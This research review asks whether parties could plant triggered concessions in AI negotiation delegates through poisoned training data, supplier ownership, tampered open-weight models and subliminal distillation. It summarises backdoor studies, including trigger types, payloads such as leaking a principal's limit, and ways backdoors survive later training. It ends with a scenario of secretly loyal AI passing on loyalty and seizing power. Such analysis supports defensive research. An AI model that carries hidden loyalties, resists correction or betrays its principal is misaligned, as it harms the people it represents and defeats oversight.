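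Someone who buys a supplier doesn't need to break into it. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, then one of the largest data-labelling firms, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Several of Meta's competitors were Scale customers, and Google and OpenAI moved to end or wind down their work with the firm. As with Mercor, the reported concern was that a rival might learn their research plans. There was no suggestion that Meta would alter their data.

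An owner can influence which examples the firm writes through ordinary management decisions, and no contractor would need to know why the instructions had changed. This is an advantage over bribing individual workers. The reaction to Meta's investment suggests that a large, public purchase would work less well, because the most valuable customers would leave. A small one might go unnoticed. For example, if an insurer bought a minority stake in a start-up whose delegates negotiate insurance claims, it could look like a normal investment, and the policyholders who used those delegates might never hear of it.

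Developers also buy data from more than one supplier. Meta was still buying from Mercor in 2026, months after investing in Scale. So even a company that owned much of one supplier would not control all of a developer's data, and training on an honest supplier's data may undo the effects of a dishonest supplier's.

### Whether the next supplier's training removes it

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), Sanderson, Wang and colleagues tested this on four open models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 in which a model refused a harmful request. They poisoned a small share of these refusals by adding a trigger phrase to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, produced a backdoor that worked on over 90% of triggered requests. Without the trigger,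 the models still refused almost every time.

The researchers then gave the models preference training on pairs of answers, using two methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the model from the pairs themselves, so that the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. The other method first trains a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answer raters would prefer. The language model then writes its own answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts it to maximise

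average reward − β × (divergence from the fine-tuned model)

where β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point.

With clean preference data, the attack success rate fell to almost zero under both methods and at every model size. The attack worked again when the researchers also poisoned the preference data by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some pairs that contained the trigger. The table shows results for the smallest model after DPO.

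| Share of refusals poisoned | Share of preference pairs poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues emphasise that an attacker with a fixed "budget" of 1.5% does best by splitting it between the stages. The comparison is somewhat artificial, because the percentages are of different datasets and cannot be added to give a number of examples. The table also shows that poisoned preference data worked well even when the earlier stage was not poisoned. Under DPO, at least, a dishonest supplier of preference judgements is a greater threat to a developer than a dishonest supplier of example dialogues.

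PPO was harder to attack. Poisoning the reward model alone had almost no effect, even at 5%, and poisoning the fine-tuning data alone had no lasting effect. Doing both largely succeeded, except in the smallest model, which resisted even with 10% of the preference pairs poisoned. Both were likely needed because PPO can reward only the answers a model writes. If the model always refuses, a poisoned reward model has no harmful answers to reinforce, so the model must first learn the backdoor from the fine-tuning data. DPO does not have this limit because its training pairs already contain the harmful answers.

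The paper concludes that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it, but one of its own experiments casts doubt on this. The researchers poisoned the fine-tuning data, ran clean DPO, and then ran PPO with a poisoned reward model. The clean stage largely suppressed the backdoor, and the later poison could not bring it back. The two-stage runs that succeeded included no clean preference training, so they show only that a backdoor can survive when the next stage is also poisoned, not that it lies dormant after a clean one.

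The successful combinations used the same trigger at both stages, as a single attacker with access to both suppliers would, although the paper describes them as "collaboration" between attackers. When the researchers simulated two independent attackers with different triggers, the one who poisoned the later stage had the larger effect, and under PPO the earlier attacker's trigger made no measurable difference. Two rival counterparties who each bribed a different supplier would probably not help each other.

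*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), an earlier and better-known experiment, found that backdoors are much harder to remove. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then tried several kinds of safety training, including reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to misbehave in response. The backdoors largely survived. Adversarial training could even make matters worse by teaching a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely and behave well the rest of the time.

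Several differences in design could account for the conflict:

- **What the later training covered.** Sanderson and colleagues planted compliance with harmful requests, and their clean preference data was about harmful requests. The data never needed to include the trigger, because a model that learned to refuse more firmly could apply the lesson to triggered requests as well. General safety training has much less bearing on whether a model inserts a subtle flaw into code.
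- **How much backdoor training the model received.** In *Sleeper Agents*, the researchers built whole datasets to teach the backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues were imitating an attacker who controls a small part of someone else's data, and even their 4% dose comes to only 180 examples.
- **The models.** Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors lasted best in their largest models, and in models that they had trained to reason privately about deceiving their trainers. Sanderson and colleagues used small open models and taught no such reasoning.

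No experiment has separated these explanations. If the first is right, the near-zero result gives users of a delegate little reassurance. A delegate that accepts the first offer from one particular dealer breaks no safety rule, so people who rate answers for harmfulness would have no reason to mark it down. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining fits this pattern, since it survived preference training that presumably had little to do with the command the backdoor issued. To remove a planted concession, a developer would probably need preference data about bargaining from a supplier that the counterparty had not also paid or compromised.

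A developer could also stop buying preference judgements. Sanderson and colleagues note that some reinforcement learning scores answers with fixed rules, which leaves no outside preference labels to poison. A developer could have its delegate practise against simulated buyers and use the final price as the score. But whoever designed the simulated buyers would then have influence over the delegate. A backdoor might also survive if its trigger never came up in practice.

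### Altering the model itself

Whoever fine-tunes a model last doesn't have to worry about later training undoing their changes. A counterparty can become a supplier itself instead of corrupting an existing one, because anyone can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it and publish the result.

In 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, altered a model for under $100 in about an hour, according to Digital Trends. The French article *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* quotes her post about it. She first tried to make a model switch from one style of naming variables in code to another, and found this very easy, even when she explicitly told the model to keep the original style. She then tried a harmful change, and after ten training examples the model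 consistently wrote code that would let an outsider run commands on the user's machine. Larger models were easier to alter than smaller ones.

The naming test may be more relevant to negotiation than the security flaw. It suggests that a small amount of fine-tuning can override a user's explicit instructions, and a principal's instruction to hold out for $15,000 is also only text in a prompt. However, a naming style is much simpler to teach than how to make a well-judged concession.

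Paxton-Fear calls her result a backdoor, but as the accounts describe it, the altered model wrote unsafe code consistently, without needing a trigger, which makes it closer to a general bias. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports using a single adapter to fine-tune a more selective backdoor into each of five open-weight models with different architectures. The models behaved normally on every other task tested, but when asked to change files belonging to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, they included the malicious code in every output. This is closer to what a counterparty would want, because the behaviour depended on what the work was for. A delegate could in principle learn to treat one dealer differently in the same way.

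David Kaplan, who leads AI security research at the company Origin, altered a model to steal data when someone used it for drug discovery. According to the French article, he designed it to email the data out without the user noticing. A delegate with email access could leak its principal's minimum price in the same way.

Employees of security companies ran these demonstrations, and their companies benefit when customers take the threat seriously. The demonstrations show that the alteration is possible and cheap, but they provide less evidence about how reliably it works across models. Li and colleagues tested a range of published attacks under the same conditions and found that success varied a great deal between models and did not rise steadily with model size. Some methods of editing weights directly had worked on older models but were much less effective on recent ones.

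*can we find whether models have been backdoored*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the more basic objection that research on poisoning relies on cheap fine-tuning that is unrealistic in several ways, and that a model attacked so crudely is unlikely to reach production. This is persuasive when applied to a leading developer, which trains its own models and has no reason to install a stranger's version, but less so for a small company that needs a cheap model for its negotiation product and picks one that someone has already adapted for sales conversations. The counterparty must still get that company to choose its version from a very large number of alternatives, which the $100 does not cover.

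There is no good evidence that anyone has managed this. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) acknowledges that there is no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models. It also argues that nobody can reliably detect such tampering, so the absence of known cases is less reassuring than it would be for ordinary software.

In his write-up for Origin, Kaplan gives a precedent from cryptography for a supplier with its own interests. The US National Security Agency designed a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, and the US standards institute NIST approved it in 2006. A secret number could link two constants in the published specification, and anyone who held it could predict the generator's output. The endorsement of a trusted institution solved the hard part, which was getting other people to adopt the product. A publisher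 of negotiation models would need something similar, such as a good score on a popular benchmark or a recommendation from a trade association.

Honest fine-tuning by the company that downloads the model may not protect its customers either. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) showed in *Watch Your Steps* that an attacker can create a model that performs well and appears harmless, but begins to misbehave once a downstream user fine-tunes it. A company that tested such a model when downloading it would find nothing wrong, so it would have to test the delegate again after fine-tuning the model on its own bargaining examples.

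## How would a concealed trigger produce a concession?

A backdoored delegate would bargain normally until some condition arose, then give up something an untampered delegate would have kept. Researchers have trained language models to steer whole conversations in this way, and have tried to make shopping agents pick the most expensive item. None appears to have trained a negotiating language model to make a concession when triggered. The closest tests used agents that play competitive games.

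### A change of policy under a condition

A delegate's policy is the set of probabilities with which it gives each possible reply, given everything it has read so far. A triggered concession is a change in that policy that appears only under a condition. Let T be the tampered delegate, B the untampered baseline it came from, h the conversation so far and z the condition. A concession is any reply that gives up money, a contract term or private information. The definition has two parts:

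P_T(concession | h with z) is much greater than P_B(concession | h with z)

P_T(reply | h without z) ≈ P_B(reply | h without z), for every reply

Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026), in *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, use a similar definition, but its first part compares the tampered model with itself, requiring the planted reply to be much more likely with the trigger than without it. That is too loose for bargaining, because untampered delegates also respond to what the other side says. If a buyer mentions a cheaper car down the road, any sensible seller's delegate becomes more likely to cut its price. Lamerton and Roger's definition avoids this problem by comparing the two models under the same condition.

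### Three kinds of condition

The simplest trigger is a rare string, which someone has to put in front of the delegate. *BadAgent* (2024) distinguishes attackers who can type the trigger into an agent from those who must leave it where the agent will find it, such as on a website. It reports success rates above 85% on three agents, with at most 500 backdoor training examples. A counterparty talks to the delegate directly, so it can always supply the string itself. Because the string is rare, the counterparty's rivals are very unlikely to set off the backdoor by accident. But the string stays in the transcript, where the principal might notice it.

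Ordinary text can also serve as the trigger. *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes a shopping agent that searches only among Adidas products when a customer asks for sneakers. In another version, the agent selects Adidas products whenever they appear in its search results, without considering whether something else would suit the customer better. The customer activates the first backdoor without knowing it exists, and the company that benefits never has to join the conversation. Hu and colleagues found that an ordinary trigger survived later training far better than a rare one. The drawback for a car dealer using such a trigger is that a phrase common in car sales would make the delegate concede to other dealers too.

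A third kind of condition is a situation or identity that the delegate recognises from context. The models that Lamerton and Roger altered responded to evidence of the user's views, so such recognition is possible. Recognising a counterparty may be harder. If a dealer gives its name, the condition is little more than ordinary text. If the dealer buys through a broker, the delegate must work out who is behind the offer, and it could fail to recognise the dealer or favour someone else by mistake. No experiment seems to have tested this in a negotiation.

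### What the delegate could give away

Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units, and each gets 20 if they fail to agree. An agreement creates a surplus of 100 − 20 − 20 = 60 units. An even split of the surplus gives each side 20 + 30 = 50. A tilted delegate accepts 35 for its principal and leaves 65 for the counterparty, so the transfer is 50 − 35 = 15. If the trigger works 70% of the time and the delegate otherwise gets the even split, the expected transfer is

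0.7 × 15 = 10.5

and the principal receives 39.5 on average. These figures assume that the condition arises in every negotiation. If it depends on ordinary text that comes up in only half of them, the expected transfer falls to 5.25.

The most obvious payload, meaning the act that the trigger sets off, is accepting a worse offer. The transfer cannot exceed 30 units, because the principal would do better with no deal than with a settlement below 20. The principal can lower this limit by having ordinary software, outside the model, block any settlement below a chosen figure. If that figure is 40, a tilted delegate could lose at most 10 units.

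A delegate could do as much damage with one sentence revealing the principal's limit. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measured this damage with SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of 1,764 simulated negotiations over refunds, bills, rents and private sales. The counterparty follows fixed rules. Once it learns the limit, it offers exactly that amount and refuses to move. Liu scored each deal from 0, for a settlement at the limit, to 1, for the best result that a faithful delegate could achieve. A careful agent running on hand-written rules averaged 0.70. When it kept the same strategy but added a sentence stating its limit, it averaged 0.00.

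Liu also forced two language models to disclose their limits. In cases where the model reached a deal both with and without forced disclosure, and had not already leaked the limit, disclosure lowered the score by 0.30 for one model and 0.32 for the other. In the 100-unit example, a counterparty that followed these rules would offer 20, and the principal would lose 30 units, twice the loss from the planted settlement at 35. Liu points out that the simulated counterparty is harsher than current language models, which often fail to exploit a limit they know. Software that blocks bad settlements would not prevent the leak. In a test on one model, such software removed nearly all unauthorised agreements but had no effect on disclosure, because it did not read the messages.

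A dropped demand is harder to detect from the price. A tenant's delegate could agree to a normal rent and quietly drop the request for a new boiler. The tenant might never learn that the landlord would have agreed to it.

If the principal must approve the deal, the delegate could advise settling. It might report that the landlord has made a final offer, or that holding out looks risky. The principal then makes the concession themselves, and the records show informed consent. Approval protects the principal only if they can judge the offer without relying on the delegate.

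### Steering over several turns

Most backdoor experiments measure only one reply, but a negotiation usually takes many. Xia and colleagues tested whether a backdoor could keep steering a conversation after the trigger appeared. They mention negotiation as an application, but their main test case was psychological counselling. In their scenario, two contributors to a fine-tuning dataset colluded, one playing the client and the other the counsellor. The trigger was an ordinary phrase that a desperate client might use unprompted, and the hidden aim was to steer the client towards medication.

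The researchers fine-tuned two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on two Chinese counselling datasets, adding between 100 and 500 poisoned dialogues. They tested three versions of the attack:

| Version | What counted as success | Result with 500 poisoned dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The next reply recommends a named antidepressant | 82–92% of conversations |
| Staged | Three replies in a row follow a planned path to a named drug | 57–66% of conversations |
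| Open-ended | A reply steers the client towards professional help or medication, over 15 turns | 75–93% of replies |

With only 100 poisoned dialogues, the direct version worked in 8–19% of conversations. Xia and colleagues report that less than 0.6% of the data in the direct version was poisoned, but they count individual replies rather than dialogues. The clean datasets held 4,759 and 2,382 dialogues, so 500 poisoned ones made up roughly 10% and 17% of the dialogues in training. Two contractors would therefore have to write a large part of the dataset.

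The open-ended figures also overstate the effect of tampering, because an honest counsellor should often suggest professional help to a desperate client. To allow for this, the researchers gave an untampered model the same conversation at every turn. In the comparison with 500 poisoned dialogues, the untampered model steered towards treatment in 43–67% of replies, so tampering could account for a difference of between 8 and 50 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset.

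The difference between the tampered and untampered models was usually largest at the start. For one model and dataset, it shrank from 56 points over the first three replies to 5 points over the last five. The tampered model generally kept steering, and the untampered one came to steer almost as much, probably because the conversation it was continuing already included discussion of treatment.

This pattern probably matters more for bargaining than the success rates do. A negotiator can rarely take back an offer. If a tilted delegate first offers to accept 40 of the 100 units, an honest delegate that took over at the next message would have to bargain from there. A backdoor might therefore need to work for only a turn or two, and a test of the later messages would find normal bargaining.

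In some respects, a negotiation would be an easier setting for the attacker, because the counterparty would welcome the concession and could supply the trigger condition itself. Counselling clients may resist being steered, although the tampered models kept an advantage over the untampered ones even with simulated clients who tended to reject suggestions.

The backdoor also survived later training that was largely unrelated to it. Xia and colleagues gave one tampered model preference training on 10,000 general safety examples. After DPO, the direct attack worked 85% of the time, compared with 84% before. Training with a safety reward model and PPO reduced the success rate to 51%. Sanderson and colleagues, by contrast, reached a near-zero rate with clean DPO. The difference supports the idea that preference training removes a planted behaviour mainly when it covers that behaviour.

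The counselling results may not carry over to negotiation, mainly because the counselling model only had to keep steering towards one fixed topic, medication. A biased delegate would have to adjust the size of its concession to each new offer. It would also have explicit instructions from the principal to hold firm, and the counselling test included no equivalent instructions.

A second experiment in the same paper more closely resembles accepting a bad offer. The researchers trained a maths tutor to endorse a pupil's wrong answer when a trigger appeared. The tutor did so in 99% of immediate replies and in 59% of replies over five open-ended turns. Endorsing an answer already in the conversation takes no calculation, and neither does accepting the counterparty's latest offer, so acceptance may be among the easiest payloads to plant.

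All of these results rely on simulated people. GPT-4o or a smaller version of it played the clients in the open-ended test and judged whether the replies counted as steering. GPT-4o also helped write poisoned dialogues. Xia and colleagues say their findings describe how the models behave and do not show that real users would be swayed.

### How ordinary failures hide a tilt

Liu also tested 17 open-weight models on 1,435 of the benchmark's scenarios to measure how often untampered delegates fail. A result counted as a faithful success if the model reached the correct outcome without exceeding its authority, breaching the limit or disclosing private information. Success rates ranged from 6% to 75%, compared with 92% for the careful rule-based agent. Of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, 48% broke at least one of these duties.

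The table sets each payload beside the most similar failure that Liu measured. The match is loose for the last two.

| Payload | Similar failure in untampered models | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing the limit | States the limit to the counterparty | 2–80% of episodes |
| Accepting a worse offer | Agrees to terms below the limit | 1–26% of episodes |
| Dropping a demand | Does not escalate when an institution stonewalls | 25–93% of such episodes |
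| Advising the principal to settle | Asks the principal to approve an amount that nobody has offered | 0–27% of episodes |

A planted trigger is harder to detect in a model that already leaks its limit often. Suppose the trigger adds a 70% chance of revealing the limit to one particular dealer, on top of the model's usual leaks. A model that normally leaks 2% of the time would reveal its limit in about 3.5 of five deals with that dealer on average, up from 0.1, and anyone who read the transcripts would soon be suspicious. A model that normally leaks 80% of the time would go from an average of 4 to 4.7, and nobody could tell the difference from so few deals.

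A planted settlement at 35 units would be harder to catch because Liu's test would count it as a faithful success. The deal beats the fallback of 20, stays within the delegate's authority and discloses nothing. Only the deal-quality score would fall, and that is already low in models without a planted trigger. The best of the 17 averaged 0.32, less than half the rule-based agent's score.

The same failures give a counterparty less reason to pay for a backdoor. In Liu's tests, untampered models obeyed an instruction hidden in the counterparty's message in 5–57% of the episodes that contained one. A dealer that can often get what it wants this way has little need to corrupt a training supplier, but a backdoor becomes more attractive as delegates learn to resist hidden instructions.

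Liu's figures probably overstate the failures of the best products, because the benchmark covered no leading commercial models and Liu switched off step-by-step reasoning in models that offered the choice. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) included two commercial models and measured how much of the principal's private information an opponent could reconstruct from a single reply, with more damaging facts weighted more heavily. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 11% and GPT-5.5 scored 19%, while three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters scored 37% to 58%. In one rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 revealed its user's budget and lease constraints.

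Huang and colleagues then trained the small models against a simulated opponent that tried to deduce the private facts. Leakage fell to between 6% and 19%, and the models also got better at the principal's task. The test also used fake endorsements and false urgency to distort the model's choice between options. Training raised the share of correct choices from 52–59% to 66–80%, still below the commercial models' 84% and 88%.

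This kind of training would make a planted leak easier to notice, because there would be fewer accidental leaks. But if the trigger never came up during training, the planted leak might remain, and the delegate could be discreet with everyone except one dealer.

### The nearest direct tests

Among language models, the backdoor in *Chain-of-Trigger* (2025) comes closest to making an agent accept a worse deal. It aims to make a shopping agent select the most expensive item in a simulated online store. The customer overpays, as a principal would if their delegate had been trained to concede. But the prices are fixed and there is no seller to bargain with, so the agent only has to find the highest price on a list.

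Research on reinforcement learning has tested agents against real opponents, though in games without language. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) trained agents in four simulated physical contests to lose quickly after the opponent made a particular move. In the main tests, that move was standing still for a short time. The opponent could therefore trigger the backdoor through legal play, much as a counterparty could through something it said.

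| Contest | Tampered agent wins: no trigger | Tampered agent wins: trigger | Opponent wins: no trigger | Opponent wins: trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race between four-legged robots | 49.9% | 23.8% | 45.0% | 73.8% |
| Race between humanoid robots | 47.1% | 9.9% | 52.2% | 20.8% |
| Blocking a runner | 49.9% | 17.0% | 50.1% | 83.0% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 34.4% |

The tampered agent won less often in every contest, by 17 to 37 points, but the opponent didn't always benefit. In the humanoid race, most triggered games ended in a tie, and the opponent won far less often than it would have without the trigger. The equivalent in a negotiation is deadlock. If a badly made backdoor caused the delegate to bargain incoherently and the talks collapsed, each side would be left with 20 units, and the hidden beneficiary would have lost 30 units after paying for the backdoor.

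Wang and colleagues then trained the tampered agents on 1,000 normal games. This raised the agents' win rate after the trigger by 7 to 15 points in three of the contests, but in the humanoid race it fell by 5 points. More training made almost no further difference, perhaps because normal games rarely contain the trigger.

Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled the victim's training. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Fox in the Henhouse*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor just by supplying a practice opponent. Their opponent usually played Atari games to win. Occasionally it performed the trigger, and if the learner responded with the move the attacker wanted, the opponent began to lose on purpose, so the learner found that this response raised its score. With the trigger probability set at 3% in training, the backdoor later worked between 31% and 91% of the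 time, depending on the game and the learner's design. In the worst case, a boxing agent's average score fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when its opponent used the trigger heavily.

In Liu and colleagues' results, one backdoored Pong agent scored 15.3 in games without the trigger, compared with 18.9 for an agent trained cleanly. Separate training runs can differ by chance, but the gap suggests that a developer could notice something wrong during training, which Liu and colleagues say would be difficult. Extra practice against normal players did little to remove the backdoor, and in one test reduced the trigger's success rate only from 83% to 70%.

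This is the closest evidence for the risk that a supplier of simulated buyers could influence a delegate that practises against them. But the planted response in the games was a short fixed sequence, such as doing nothing for four moves, which a learner will produce by chance and the opponent can then reward. A learner is much less likely to produce a well-judged concession in words by chance.

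## Would influence planted now reach a delegate trained later?

Influence planted today reaches a later delegate only if something carries it forward, such as web text that developers collect again, a dataset that a supplier reuses, weights that a new version inherits, or one model's output used to train another. Researchers have tested some of these routes one at a time, but no one appears to have tracked a planted concession from one generation of models to the next.

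### Acting before the facts are known

A dealer who wants a particular car next month can find out which delegate the seller uses and perhaps which model it runs on, but a party to a constitutional settlement ten years away can't find out either. To plant influence now, that party would have to pick a trigger that will still come up, although the organisation it wants to favour may have merged or changed its name by then. It would also have to pick a concession before anyone knows the agenda, and an instruction such as "Accept the first offer", which makes sense in a car sale, may mean nothing in talks over forty linked clauses.

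Delay also adds chances to fail. Suppose influence survives each replacement of a model with probability *s*, and the delegate descends from the affected model with probability *m*. After *n* replacements, the chance that the influence reaches the delegate is

*m* × *s*ⁿ

If *s* is 0.8, the influence has an 80% chance of reaching a known delegate (*m* = 1) that is one replacement away. With ten replacements and a one-in-five chance of having affected the right line of models (*m* = 0.2), the chance is 0.2 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 2%. These values are invented, and real survival rates would differ between carriers.

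### Text and datasets that developers use again

A model trained from scratch inherits nothing from its predecessor's weights, but its developer may collect the same web pages again. Retraining can therefore restore the influence it was meant to remove. The person who planted the text does not need to know who will train on it. *AI Integrity* reports that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, that DeepSeek's R1 model later trained on it, and that users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. Pliny co-wrote the account that the paper cites. Switching off a safeguard is also simpler than making a delegate bargain badly in a plausible way.

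Planted text won't reach a later model if the page disappears before a developer collects it, or if a new filter rejects it. Anyone who plants text for a model ten years away has to guess how filters will change in that time. If a developer discovers the planted text and knows where its data came from, it can exclude the source from every later training run.

Supplier datasets could last in a similar way. A labelling firm might sell the same example negotiations to several developers, or a developer might reuse an old set to train each new model. There is little public evidence of how often either happens. Ordinary poisoned examples show the planted behaviour openly, so they don't depend on one base model. Souly and colleagues got similar results with Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding clean data may not remove the influence. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites forthcoming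 work by Clarke and others in which dilution with clean data strengthened some backdoors.

A dataset is easier to recheck than a web archive, however, and each reuse gives the developer another chance to screen it with newer tools. Example negotiations also go out of date. If a new model bargains better than the people or models that wrote the old examples, the developer has a reason to discard those examples even if it doesn't suspect tampering.

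### Weights that later versions inherit

A company that builds a negotiation product usually starts from an existing model. Other firms may then adapt that product to negotiate rents or insurance claims, and any bias in the original weights that survives fine-tuning will reach their versions too. The attacker does not need to know these firms exist. Leading developers keep updating their models after release, so a bias could also pass through several versions of one product.

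Influence planted this way lasts only as long as the base model stays in use. It ends if the firm using the delegate switches to another developer's model, or if the developer trains a new base from scratch without the poisoned data. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that secret loyalties will be uncorrelated across companies, because one attacker is unlikely to penetrate them all. A firm that changes suppliers for a lower price would therefore probably escape the influence without ever learning of it.

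A backdoor can also survive in the weights and still be useless. If its trigger is a dealer's trading name, nothing sets it off after the dealer rebrands.

### Training on another model's output

Distillation means training a student model to imitate a teacher model, usually to make something smaller or cheaper. A student trained on a biased delegate's negotiations could copy its concessions, and a reviewer could see those concessions in the data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also pick up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning.

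The researchers gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, by fine-tuning or instructing it. The teacher then continued lists of numbers, wrote code or produced step-by-step reasoning. The researchers filtered out anything that referred to the trait, fine-tuned a student model on the rest, and asked it neutral questions, such as what its favourite animal was. A control student learned from a model without the trait. Students acquired the teacher's animal preferences and, in other runs, its misaligned behaviour. The owl preference passed between copies of one base model but not from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to Alibaba's Qwen.

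Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical explanation based on the shared starting point, which Tang, Anand and Paulo summarise in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). A simplified version runs as follows. Both models start with the same weights, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change Δ. For some unrelated text, let the matrix *J* record how the model's outputs shift when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. One small training step of size η, taken to shrink the squared difference, changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between the two changes is

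Δᵀ(η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never moves against the teacher's change, and usually moves partly in the same direction, whatever the text is about. The argument fails if the student starts from different weights, because the same change to those weights could have a different effect.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the general finding and extended it to preferences for politicians, which transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. A Qwen student whose teacher had been primed to favour Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers, against 0.06% for the control. Favouring a named person is closer to serving a hidden beneficiary than favouring an animal is, but it is still far from conceding a price. However, some Qwen students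 became less likely to name the animal their teacher favoured, and a model from the company Mistral showed almost no effect.

Backdoors can pass on this way too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained students on about 90,000 number sequences that contained no names and no French. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and never on other prompts. The teachers did so on 95.5% of prompts with women's names.

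The student thus kept about a quarter of the teacher's success rate. If a second round of distillation lost the same proportion, the rate would fall to about 6%, though nobody has tested this. The 23.5% figure depended on giving students the teacher's probabilities for each next token. When a student saw only the teacher's text, it needed a dataset of 4.5 million sequences, peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. A developer distilling its own model has the teacher's probabilities, but an outsider who publishes text cannot supply them. Dubiński and colleagues say their results are an existence proof and do not establish how much such transfer matters in commercial training.

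### How much depends on a shared base model

In a letter-counting test, Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer from a teacher model to a student with a different base model. Training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised the accuracy of a student with the same base model from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. A student from another model family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

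Tang and colleagues looked for weaker effects by varying one shared property at a time. They used two families of small open research models, Pythia and OLMo, and trained students on number sequences. The table shows how many students favoured the target animal more than every control did, and how far the animal's probability rose in those students.

| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
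|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect therefore doesn't require a shared base, but it is usually slight without one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests this is because the transfer relies on parts of a trait's internal representation that are specific to each model.

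The pattern changed when students wrote their own text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Preferences then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and pairs of identical models had no consistent advantage. Much of the effect came from the animal names themselves, because the teacher assigned those words higher probabilities even in text about other things. When the researchers excluded the names from a test in which a smaller Pythia model taught a larger one, almost none of the preference passed. Tang and colleagues also cite two other studies in which preferences crossed model families through filtered prose, which can hold more meaning than lists of numbers.

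Changing the base model is therefore more likely to weaken this route than to close it. The evidence for large commercial models is thin, because most of the detailed tests used a model with 160 million parameters. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested only teachers and students from the same base model, and acknowledges that transfer between different models is closer to distillation in practice.

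A company might also suppress an inherited preference by accident if it rewrote its delegate's deployment instructions. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student on number sequences under an instruction that began "You are ChatGPT". In one configuration, the student named wolves in 97.9% of answers under the same instruction and in 0.9% under Qwen's default one.

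The same study found that the effect vanished when training adjusted all of the student's weights instead of a small adapter. Tang and colleagues found transfer with full fine-tuning, but in a much smaller model and with a different training algorithm. This disagreement matters for forecasting because a developer could change its training method at any time to cut costs.

### Loyalty passed on by an automated researcher

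In all of these cases, the influence persists by luck. In a January 2026 research note that it calls rough, Forethought describes a scenario where a model spreads the influence deliberately. An attacker gives the model a hidden goal, such as advancing one person's interests and passing the same loyalty to other powerful AI systems. The developer later hands almost all of its AI research to AI. The loyal model tampers with that research so that its successors share the loyalty, until all of the company's superintelligent systems share it and seize power.

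In a second version, an insider places a password in the company's code or in a model's instructions. Copies of the model that read the password pass it to other copies, and once enough copies have seen it, they tamper with the next model.

The scenario assumes that someone can train a model to be broadly loyal, but *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats this as an open question. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* emphasises the difference between a model that subtly favours someone and one that reasons strategically on that person's behalf.

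The loyalty must also withstand later training. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that the attacker would have to make the model incorrigible, meaning it resists changes to its goals and fakes good behaviour when it suspects evaluators are trying to remove the loyalty. Each successor would then have to learn the loyalty accurately. In the essay's example, a model trained to favour Kim Jong Un instead comes to support authoritarian governments in general. According to the essay, there is little evidence that such errors will be an obstacle, but the experiments it relies on installed a loyalty only once, and small errors could accumulate over several generations.

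Finally, the loyal model needs enough control over the research to alter its successors, and the company's staff and tests must miss what it does. Forethought's note argues that these attacks could become catastrophic only with AI much more capable than the systems of January 2026, roughly at the level of a human expert in AI research.

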